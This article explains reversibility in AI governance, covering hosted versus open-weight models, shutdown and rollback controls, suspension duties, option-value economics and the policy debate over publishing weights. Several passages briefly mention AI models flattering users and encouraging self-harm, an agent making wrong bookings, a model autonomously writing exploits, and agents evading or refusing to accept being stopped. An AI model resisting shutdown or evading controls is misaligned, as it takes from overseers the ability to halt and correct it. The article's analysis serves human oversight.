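# Reversibility and human override in AI governance: shutdown, weight release and suspension duties

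## Hosted services, published weights and the means of stopping them

In AI governance, reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a decision about an AI system after seeing its results. The subject comes up most often when a developer chooses how to make a model available. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can slow, suspend or shut off the service, and can switch it back on later. If it publishes the model's files instead, it gives up those powers over every downloaded copy. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about how much this difference should matter, and much of their disagreement depends on technical facts about what a model is and where it runs.

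### Where a model runs

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Developers store weights as files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has about 405 billion weights. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running it in a compact format takes 405 gigabytes of memory and at least eight high-end graphics processors, which alone cost roughly $200,000. Some much smaller models run on a personal computer.

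In a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the provider owns or rents, and users receive only the model's output, such as text or an image. A user types a question into an app, or a customer's program sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider's software checks which account sent the request, often filters it, and passes it to the model. The model then computes an answer, a step known as inference. A second filter may screen the answer before the provider sends it back.

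Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines, so no request reaches the developer. They can also train the model further (fine-tuning), compress it or merge it with another, producing a derivative the developer has never seen. Developers can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that whoever runs the model can trivially switch them off.

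Because the largest open models need expensive hardware, many people use them through a hosting company, which has much the same controls over its customers as the provider of a closed model. Partnership on AI notes in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that hosts running inference on their own platforms can monitor usage. After the weights are published, each operator can shut down only the copies it runs, so no single operator can shut down every copy.

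### What a host can do, and what publication takes away

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the controls a developer has while it hosts a model, and argue that it loses all of them for any downloaded copy. The comparison below sorts these controls into six groups.

| Control | On a hosted service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can see requests, spot unusual activity and investigate abuse | The developer sees nothing of the use |
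| Rate limits | The host can cap how much each account uses | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
| Account suspension | The host can block a user at any time | The developer has no account to block |
| Updating safeguards | The host can change filters or the model for all users at once | The developer can publish a fix, which holders may ignore |
| Rollback | The host can return all users to an earlier version | The newer version stays in circulation |
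| Shutdown | The host can stop serving the model | The developer can take down its own download page; existing copies still run |

Some control remains even in the case in the last row. Platforms where developers post models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove the files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers removal a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Removal does little to stop a motivated person, who can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

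Casper and colleagues describe two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch.

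Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. Keeping weights private therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Its size depends on how much the developer expects to learn by waiting and on what everyone else forgoes in the meantime.

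### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. A decision is reversible to the extent that someone can undo its effects at a cost they can accept and while undoing them is still useful. The definition includes cost because almost anything looks reversible to a person with unlimited money. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI systems can change course mid-task, classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much. Time matters too, since a bank may be willing to recall a mistaken transfer within the hour but unable to do so a month later.

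The most detailed scale of reversibility covers agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as browsers, code and payment services. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five grades. The scale starts with actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. Next come changes that the agent's owner can undo exactly, and then changes for which the owner can compensate, leaving a small difference that the owner accepts. The last grade covers anything that delivers content to outsiders, because restoring a backup doesn't erase what they have already read.

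Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They had files and databases in mind, but the test fits model weights well. A developer that publishes a model by mistake has a full record of the earlier state and can delete the download page unaided, but it fails the third requirement as soon as one outsider has the files.

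Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can call. About 62% of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do, 115 received the least reversible grade. These labels are drafts, and the count of 115 could be off in either direction. When one author reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, his ratings matched the draft in 75 of 148 cases, and where he disagreed, he mostly rated the tool less reversible. But each label reflects the most far-reaching thing the tool can do, so everyday use may be milder.

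### Access, possession and effects

People who argue about "switching off" an AI model often conflate access to the model, possession of its weights, and the effects it has already had.

Access to a hosted model is the easiest thing to withdraw and restore. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts that Anthropic withdrew two models from all users in June 2026 after a US government order, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Retirement can also be temporary if the host keeps the weights. A host that erased its only copy could not restore the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could offer the models again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process,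 according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Once other people hold a model's weights, the developer usually cannot regain sole possession of them. A developer may publish the weights deliberately, but theft would cause the same loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known case of such theft that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. Copies also cross borders easily, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

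Stopping an AI system does not undo what it has already done, whether it runs on a hosted service or from published weights. For example, a furniture wholesaler might use an agent on a hosted service to book its deliveries. The agent reads each order, picks a haulier, reserves a slot on the haulier's website, pays a deposit and emails the customer a date. One morning it books the wrong week for sixty orders, and at noon the provider suspends the service. The suspension works perfectly, and nobody outside the provider has ever held the weights, but the deposits have already left the wholesaler's account and sixty customers have arranged to be at home on the wrong day.

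*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, separates three kinds of rollback that the wholesaler might now want. The wholesaler could correct what the agent has stored in its memory, compensate for the half-finished batch of bookings, or try to reverse the payments and emails themselves. The last kind matters most, but the surveyed systems support it least. *Task-State Governance* (2026) would class a second email cancelling the first as a compensation, and it classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. A refund would depend on the haulier's agreement.

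Restoring an earlier state can destroy work done since. If the wholesaler resets its order database to its state at dawn, it loses every order its staff have entered since then. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with files, restoring a snapshot recovered the original text but erased the edits a colleague had made in the meantime.

### Four tools

Interruption capability is the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down a running system. The wholesaler might have a button that pauses the agent and, as a backup, a way to cancel the agent's login at the haulier and block its payment card. The backup matters because, as Perez stresses, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, for instance if the agent has already handed half the bookings to another agent. The state in which the system stops also matters. For systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk,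 the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls for a stop procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Here that would mean that no deposit has gone out without a matching booking.

A takeover interface lets a person take over the agent's task. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, distinguish it from interruption, which only pauses or stops the agent. For example, a clerk at the wholesaler would take control of the agent's browser, correct the date on the haulier's page and hand the browser back. Commercial agents already have such controls. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes "Take Over" buttons in Manus and in OpenAI's Operator, and Operator prompts users to record what they changed before it resumes. The research system in *Magentic-UI* (2025) lets users pause the agent, act in the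 browser themselves and then restart it. Feng and colleagues note that nobody has settled how to treat a step already under way. If the clerk clicks while a payment is going through, the agent could abort at once or finish the payment first, and either may be wrong.

Logging means recording what the system did and on what basis. If the log ties each payment to an order and a booking, the wholesaler can find the sixty bad bookings among several hundred good ones without staff having to check them all by hand. Logging has to be built in beforehand, because no one can later trace actions that the system did not record as it took them. A log restores nothing by itself, and it meets only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements.

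A suspension duty is a legal obligation to stop using or supplying a system when a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. The other three tools only make a stop possible. Under the AI Act, a business that uses a high-risk system must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Booking lorries probably falls outside the high-risk class, though screening job applicants would fall inside it. The wholesaler could still write a similar rule into its own procedures, such as keeping the agent off after two batches of wrong dates in a week until somebody has found the cause.

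### Between fully hosted and fully open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access that developers can give to a model. At the most closed level, a company keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. At the next three, the public can use the model only through a particular application (Midjourney v7), through an API (Claude 4), or through an API that also lets customers fine-tune it (GPT-5). At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. At the sixth, developers also release training data and code, with some restrictions on use, and at the seventh they release everything without restrictions.

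The steps towards full release of a model differ greatly in how much they reduce reversibility. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API may change its behaviour a great deal, but the altered version stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can detect misuse and withdraw it. If the provider releases the weights, the customer has the files and recall is impossible. Releasing the data and code as well gives researchers more to study but makes almost no difference to reversibility.

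Sharing weights with selected parties falls between those two steps. A developer might give the files to auditors before a launch, or offer a gated download to organisations that identify themselves and accept terms, an arrangement that Toh and Jain allow for some models below the frontier. The developer then knows who has copies and can require them by contract to delete the files on request, but it cannot check remotely that they have done so. How reversible the release is depends on the recipients' honesty and care, and a single leak can make the weights public. Contracts are even less reliable with strangers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

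Developers can also move through the levels over time in a staged release. They first give partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and adjust their safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. They can reverse each stage until the weights are public.

### Three positions

Some argue that the most dangerous models should stay on servers where somebody can stop them. Toh and Jain take this view of frontier systems but favour open weights for weaker ones. Defenders of open weights would rather governments regulate how people use models. They can cite the benefits Tse and colleagues list, including independent scrutiny, private use on local machines and less dependence on a handful of firms. They judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Advocates of staged release, such as Özcan and colleagues,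 would make a model more open as evidence of its safety grows.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for keeping models hosted would be weaker if developers could make published weights hard to misuse, or if they learned little by waiting to publish. It would also be weaker if hosted systems proved hard to stop in practice, whether because agents evade the controls, staff do not use them in time, or so many customers depend on the service that no one dares to stop it. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, they would still disagree about what the law should require of developers and users, and about whether a company, a regulator or a court should have the power to order a stop.

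## The case for keeping dangerous models stoppable

People who want the most dangerous models kept on servers argue from option value, meaning that a developer that keeps the weights can still act on what it learns later. They do not have to show that any particular model will turn out to be harmful. Economists worked out how to value this ability in the 1970s.

### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the choice between developing a wild valley now and leaving it alone while scientists are still finding out what lives there. An owner who leaves the valley alone can still develop it later, but development is permanent. Analysts usually estimated the average benefit of each option and chose the larger. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method understates the case for leaving the valley alone, and Claude Henry published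 a similar result the same year.

The method goes wrong because it fixes the later decision today. In practice the owner can wait, see what the scientists have found and then choose. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the missing value as a difference:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures, and max is the better of two results. The owner learns before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. The first term can never be smaller, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway. This holds even if the owner is not risk-averse and cares only about average outcomes.

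Henry's result is that a rational person who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position now. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for this among subjects choosing portfolios and investments. Theorists later debated whether it also holds when people choose how much to commit, rather than all or nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, concluded that it mostly does, with two exceptions they consider special. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, which the original work already covers.

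The value of keeping options open is uncertain and seems to vary by case. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered far less than ordinary problems such as pricing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. It also reports a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, in which the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what the average respondent would pay.

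### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must either host it or publish it. Let p be the chance that the model later proves harmful, and L the loss if it then keeps running. A stop averts a share s of that loss and costs C. Hosting instead of publishing forgoes a benefit D. Hosting is better when

p(sL − C) > D

Suppose p = 0.02 and, in millions of dollars, L = 1,000, C = 50 and D = 10. If a stop averts 90% of the loss, the left side is 0.02 × (900 − 50) = 17, which is more than 10, so the developer should host the model. If a stop averts only 40%, the left side is 0.02 × (400 − 50) = 7, so the developer should publish it. The break-even point is 55%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, and the choice changes only because a stop averts less of the loss in the second.

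The 17 is option value in Fisher's sense. A developer with no prospect of learning more would let the model run, because shutting it down at the outset would lose 50 to avert an expected loss of 18. A developer that learns first stops the model only in the 2% of cases where it proves harmful, and gains 850 each time, for an expected gain of 17. The OECD chapter warns against adding option value as a separate benefit to a properly done analysis, which here would count the 17 twice.

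| Quantity | Value in the example | What it depends on in practice |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of harm | 0.02 | What tests and early use reveal about the model |
| L, loss if it keeps running | 1,000 | What the model can do, and whether safeguards built into published weights could limit the harm |
| s, share a stop averts | 0.9 or 0.4 | Whether the controls work, whether AI systems accept being stopped, and whether people act in time |
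| C, cost of stopping | 50 | How many customers rely on the service and how hard it is to restart |
| D, benefit lost by hosting | 10 | What people can do with open weights that they can't do with a hosted service |

Marginal risk mainly affects s. If anyone can download an equally capable rival model, stopping the hosted model prevents little harm, because the people misusing it will switch to the rival.

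Under the same rule, weaker models should be published. If L is halved to 500 and s stays at 0.9, the left side falls to 8. Toh and Jain similarly distinguish weaker models from frontier models because the expected harm from having no control left rises with a model's capability and autonomy. They add that tests of the original model are weak evidence about its derivatives, since people have cheaply removed safety training from published weights. If that is right, p is higher for a published model than its tests suggest.

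### What the inequality leaves out

The example assumes somebody notices the harm. If the host notices only half the time, the 17 becomes 8.5 and publishing is better. Publishing is also better if false alarms lead the host to stop more than one harmless model in seven, at the same loss of 50 each time. Stopping the hosted model does nothing about a stolen copy.

The inequality also leaves out considerations that favour hosting. It treats the choice as permanent, but a developer that hosts a model today can publish the weights next year, so the developer may lose the benefit D only for a while.

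The cost C is also less simple than it looks, because a stop is sometimes irreversible. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) lists the shutdown of critical infrastructure, the use of force and the release of self-propagating code among the decisions that are very hard to reverse.

The inequality is hard to use when the possible loss is very large. If L is a million instead of a thousand and s is 0.9, hosting is the better choice whenever p exceeds about one in 90,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely, so the answer depends on whose guess the developer uses.

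Finally, the host must be willing and able to stop the model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a caution from research on business investment that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the holder has a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision to make later. A host that has no tested way to halt its model, or would never dare to use one, has given up D and gained nothing. Supporters therefore want a working way to halt the model as well as the weights held back.

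### Why leave it to law

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give the standard economic reason to doubt that companies will keep their own models stoppable, which is that private firms bear only part of the damage they cause. In the example above, a company that would bear 5% of L avoids 45 in losses by stopping a model it knows to be harmful, but stopping costs it 50, so it would do better to keep the model running. A suspension duty is meant for such a company, and bills such as California's SB 1047 and the AI Kill Switch Act have sought to require companies to be able to halt their models.

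Acemoglu and Lensman's own model covers a whole economy. Firms in many sectors can switch to a powerful new technology, but if a disaster reveals that it is harmful, some sectors cannot switch back. They find that the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, speeding up as time passes without a disaster. A technology that improves faster generally calls for slower adoption, because its potential damage grows with its abilities. It may also help to keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

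Shu and Wei argue for the same point from the number of decisions AI systems make. If each action has a small chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p of one in 100,000 and 100,000 actions, that is 63%. They would require human authorisation for the decisions that are hardest to undo, rather than try to prove that a system is always right. The independence assumption is doubtful, since copies of one model share its faults and may all fail on the same day. But shared faults are not reassuring, and they make a single switch that reaches every copy more useful.

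### Where the knowledge comes from

Option value depends on learning, and Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn more over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. For example, a company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast to be worth extracting. If people can learn only by taking an irreversible action, the case for doing some of it gets stronger. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the preference for waiting can then disappear, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

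AI developers learn a lot from seeing their systems used. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) builds a two-period model in which harms are discovered only as people adopt the technology, and he finds that faster adoption is often right. The case for speed is stronger if adoption is reversible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology does damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. In Gans's model, if society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at once when the chance that the technology is harmful is below about 39%. If it can't, the limit falls to about 15%.

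Gans offers this as an argument against delaying AI, but it also supports hosting models, because hosting provides much of the information without the irreversible step of releasing the weights.

A developer cannot learn from a hosted service what strangers will build once they can retrain the weights. It may be able to discover some of this in other ways, such as by attacking its own safeguards or giving the weights to a few trusted testers. Whether such trials reveal enough is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between kinds of harm.

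### Governments' option of restraint

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies the same reasoning to states. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that favours halting dangerous AI development. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later came to believe it was too dangerous. It argues that they should protect that option while doing so is easy, but does not call on them to make that judgement now.

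Under the plan of restraint Barnett has in mind, governments would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets people train powerful models with less computing. Rival states would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous. The paper lists 15 developments that would make the plan harder or impossible, and sorts them by how easily they could be undone.

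| Barnett's class | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can operate without people |
| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
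| Reversible (4) | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The top row consists of knowledge and copies, which people can't give back, while the bottom row consists mostly of political decisions, which politicians can reverse. The classes are Barnett's judgements and some could be argued either way, but the top row is hard to dispute. The computing needed for a given ability is estimated to fall by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A limit on computing set today would therefore be a hundred times too high in a little over four years at the slow rate, or just over one year at the fast rate.

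### Deletion that nobody can verify

Barnett puts *developing* a catastrophically dangerous model in the top row, alongside releasing it. That is a stronger claim than most advocates of hosting make. If it is right, keeping the weights private is not enough to keep the decision reversible.

A developer cannot prove it has deleted a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Training normally spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records of the whole process, someone could try to reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. Inspectors who arrive after training cannot rule out that someone has already removed a copy. A state could therefore delete every copy and still have no way to convince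 its rivals that it had.

Running a model is also much harder to police than training one. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, restricting its use requires monitoring small clusters as well as large ones.

*ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to remove the influence of particular data from a model and then prove cryptographically that a service's answers come from the corrected weights. The proof cannot show that nobody kept the old weights. The paper leaves physical deletion out of scope and notes that secure deletion often needs trusted hardware.

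How much proof of a shutdown is needed depends on who has to be convinced. If a hosted model gives bad medical advice, customers and regulators want it out of service. The host can do that, and a forgotten backup does no harm. Rival governments need to know that no copy survives anywhere if they fear the model could help design a weapon or automate the research that leads to one. Barnett concedes that many of the paper's measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much lower assurance.

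The distinction also complicates promises like Anthropic's to preserve the weights of retired models. For a model in Barnett's top row, the archived copy would be the hazard. Barnett proposes not training such a model at all, which moves the key decision from publication to before training, when developers know far less about the model.

### Whether the waiting ever ends

Critics object that option value can justify endless delay, because there is always more to learn, and that people go without the benefits in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI far beyond human ability. Considering only the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise die of age and disease, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing such a system to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

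Arrow and Fisher wrote in 1974, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. An irreversible act can therefore still be the right one. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting is valuable only if it is likely to bring information that could change the decision, or if the act will become more beneficial with time. The post also notes that delay often reduces the benefits and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

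The worked example can show how the ability to stop a model loses value as time passes without signs of harm. Let D = 10 be the benefit lost in each year of hosting, and suppose that a year of hosted use has an 80% chance of exposing a harmful model. At the start, the ability to stop is worth 0.8 × 17 = 13.6, which is more than D, so the developer should host. After a year with no sign of harm, the chance that the model is harmful has dropped from 2% to about 0.4%, and the ability to stop is worth only 2.8, so the developer should publish. If hosted use could not reveal harm, the ability to stop would have no value even at the start.

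Bostrom is also less opposed to pausing than his surgery comparison suggests. For many of the settings he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which requires a means of holding the system back. But he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Barnett's version of the argument is more vulnerable to the objection. Barnett argues that governments will not see a point of no return coming, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or can tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The paper therefore recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring hardware, requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and opening talks between the United States and China. Barnett stresses that none of these measures halts AI development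 and calls their costs relatively small, but gives no figure. However, governments that can't recognise the danger point can't easily tell when the danger has passed, and the paper names no finding that would let them lift the measures. An advocate of hosting can avoid this problem by saying in advance what would end the wait, such as a fixed period of monitored use together with failed attempts by outside testers to use the model for harm.

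## The case for open weights and for regulating use

Most defenders of open weights accept that nobody can recall a published model. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on US policy dated 24 July, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse but still opposes restrictions. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

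The letter's signatories include the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and also chip makers and cloud companies that earn more when customers run their own models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed within days although they offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. The letter is therefore good evidence of general support for open weights, but only weakly indicates what its signatories think about the most dangerous ones.

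### Who else can use the switch

Governments can use a company's ability to shut down harmful models to stop useful ones too. Defenders of open weights usually cite the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. In the blog essay *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, the technology entrepreneur Granier argues that the order worked because the government had only one company to instruct, and that users could have kept working if they had held copies of the models. Granier calls this option "exit" and thinks people with power behave better when others can leave.

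Civil-liberties groups worry about the government's motives. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argue that the Pentagon had earlier sanctioned Anthropic to punish it for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. They also consider the June order arbitrary, because rival models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that such opaque decisions conflict with the rule of law.

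Keeping a model closed also gives control to the company that developed it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for everyone who uses it, whereas people who download a model can change those choices. Thinking Machines, which publishes its models, adds in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that without strong open models, the skill of training and running AI could end up in a few laboratories. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers who worry about misuse, also accepts that some models might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

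But copies of a model that survive a wrongful shutdown order also survive a justified one. Whether it is worse to lose access wrongly or to be unable to withdraw a model depends on the model. For one that drafts contracts, wrongly losing access is probably the bigger danger. For one that could help someone make a pandemic virus, it is hard to believe that the risk of losing access outweighs the risk of never being able to withdraw it.

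Copies also give less protection than Granier suggests. They preserve only the model that people already have, and a government can still forbid the developer to publish the next one. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among suppliers of chips and computing, so whoever controls the hardware keeps some power over people who run large models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries most about power concentrating in an authoritarian government that has the strongest model in the world, perhaps one it trained in secret, and publishing the weights of other models would not prevent that.

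Another way to guard against abuse is to limit who may order a stop and on what grounds. For example, a court blocked the Pentagon's sanctions with a preliminary injunction. Such legal protection is slower and less certain than having a copy of the model's weights, but it still allows justified stops.

### Responsibility follows control

Suppose a lender downloads an open-weight model, trains it further on old loan files and lets it reject applicants without staff review. If the model rejects people unfairly, a rule against publishing weights seems an odd remedy, because the lender chose the training files, the use and the lack of review. Granier would put the legal duty on deployers such as lenders, hospitals and firms that synthesise DNA.

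Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, develops this into a general rule. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, open-source software for running websites, and he compares the two cases. If somebody builds a fraudulent site with Drupal, the site's owner is responsible. But Drupal's security team controls when it announces a flaw and its fix, so it answers for that. With AI models, he would divide the duties like this:

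| Actor | What it controls | Its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing, documentation and whether to publish | Testing and release decisions |
| Distributor, such as Hugging Face | Information about a file's origin, security checks and access restrictions | Accurate provenance and intact files |
| Product builder | The data and tools the system can reach, human approval and logs | Permissions and deployment |
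| User | What the system is used for | Deliberate misuse |

Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He gave up the idea because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

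Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about deliberate misuse in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They argue that restricting releases burdens companies that make tools instead of the people who do harm with them. They would rather focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover. Their most persuasive example is DNA synthesis. An attacker who wants to build a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. A DNA synthesis firm that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer got it from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Unlike a ban on publication, screening would also help against misuse of a stolen model.

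Supporters of open weights also cite the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison gives their case only limited support, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that can design weapons could be used to harm others.

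Rules on use work best when the harmful decision passes through an identifiable organisation that fears a penalty. Regulators can easily find and fine a lender, but they would struggle to find somebody running a modified model on rented machines under a false name. Amodei makes this point about proposals to ban American businesses from using Chinese open models, because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Rules that bind only legitimate deployers have the same limitation.

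Resilience has gaps too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is little concrete evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Amodei worries especially about biology, where an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while a defence against a new virus takes years. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and that the US government is not good at this. They argue that the government should improve, since restrictions will eventually fail. They may be right that restrictions will fail, but policymakers still have to decide what to do until then.

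Buytaert's rule also applies to publishers, because a developer controls whether to publish. Buytaert accepts that, for a sufficiently dangerous model, this decision may be the last time anyone has meaningful control. The rule supports leaving publication unregulated only where someone further down the chain could still prevent the harm.

### Marginal risk

An open model that explains how a poison works may add nothing to what a library offers. Kapoor and colleagues built their 2024 framework around this observation and applied it to two cases. The framework has six steps, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, for estimating marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds compared with closed models or older technology.

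| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, with which resources | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Establish the existing risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one bot produced over 100,000 such images |
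| 3. Establish the existing defences | Layered security, patching, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Open models let non-experts make images of a specific person, with documented victims |
| 5. Judge how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Withholding the models is no longer feasible; acting against specially tailored models and the images is |
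| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to tools and invest in them | Existing models will stay in misuse whatever safeguards later ones have |
| Conclusion in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

In the second case, the same marginal risk method produced an unfavorable result for open models. This matters because people sometimes treat "marginal risk" as a euphemism for "no risk".

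The first conclusion is now dated. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open model with that ability would need a new analysis, particularly at steps 4 and 5. Defenders could also use it, but many hospitals and small public bodies are slow to patch their software.

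Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They wrote that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were insufficient to show that open models had raised the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that most research still did not evaluate marginal risk.

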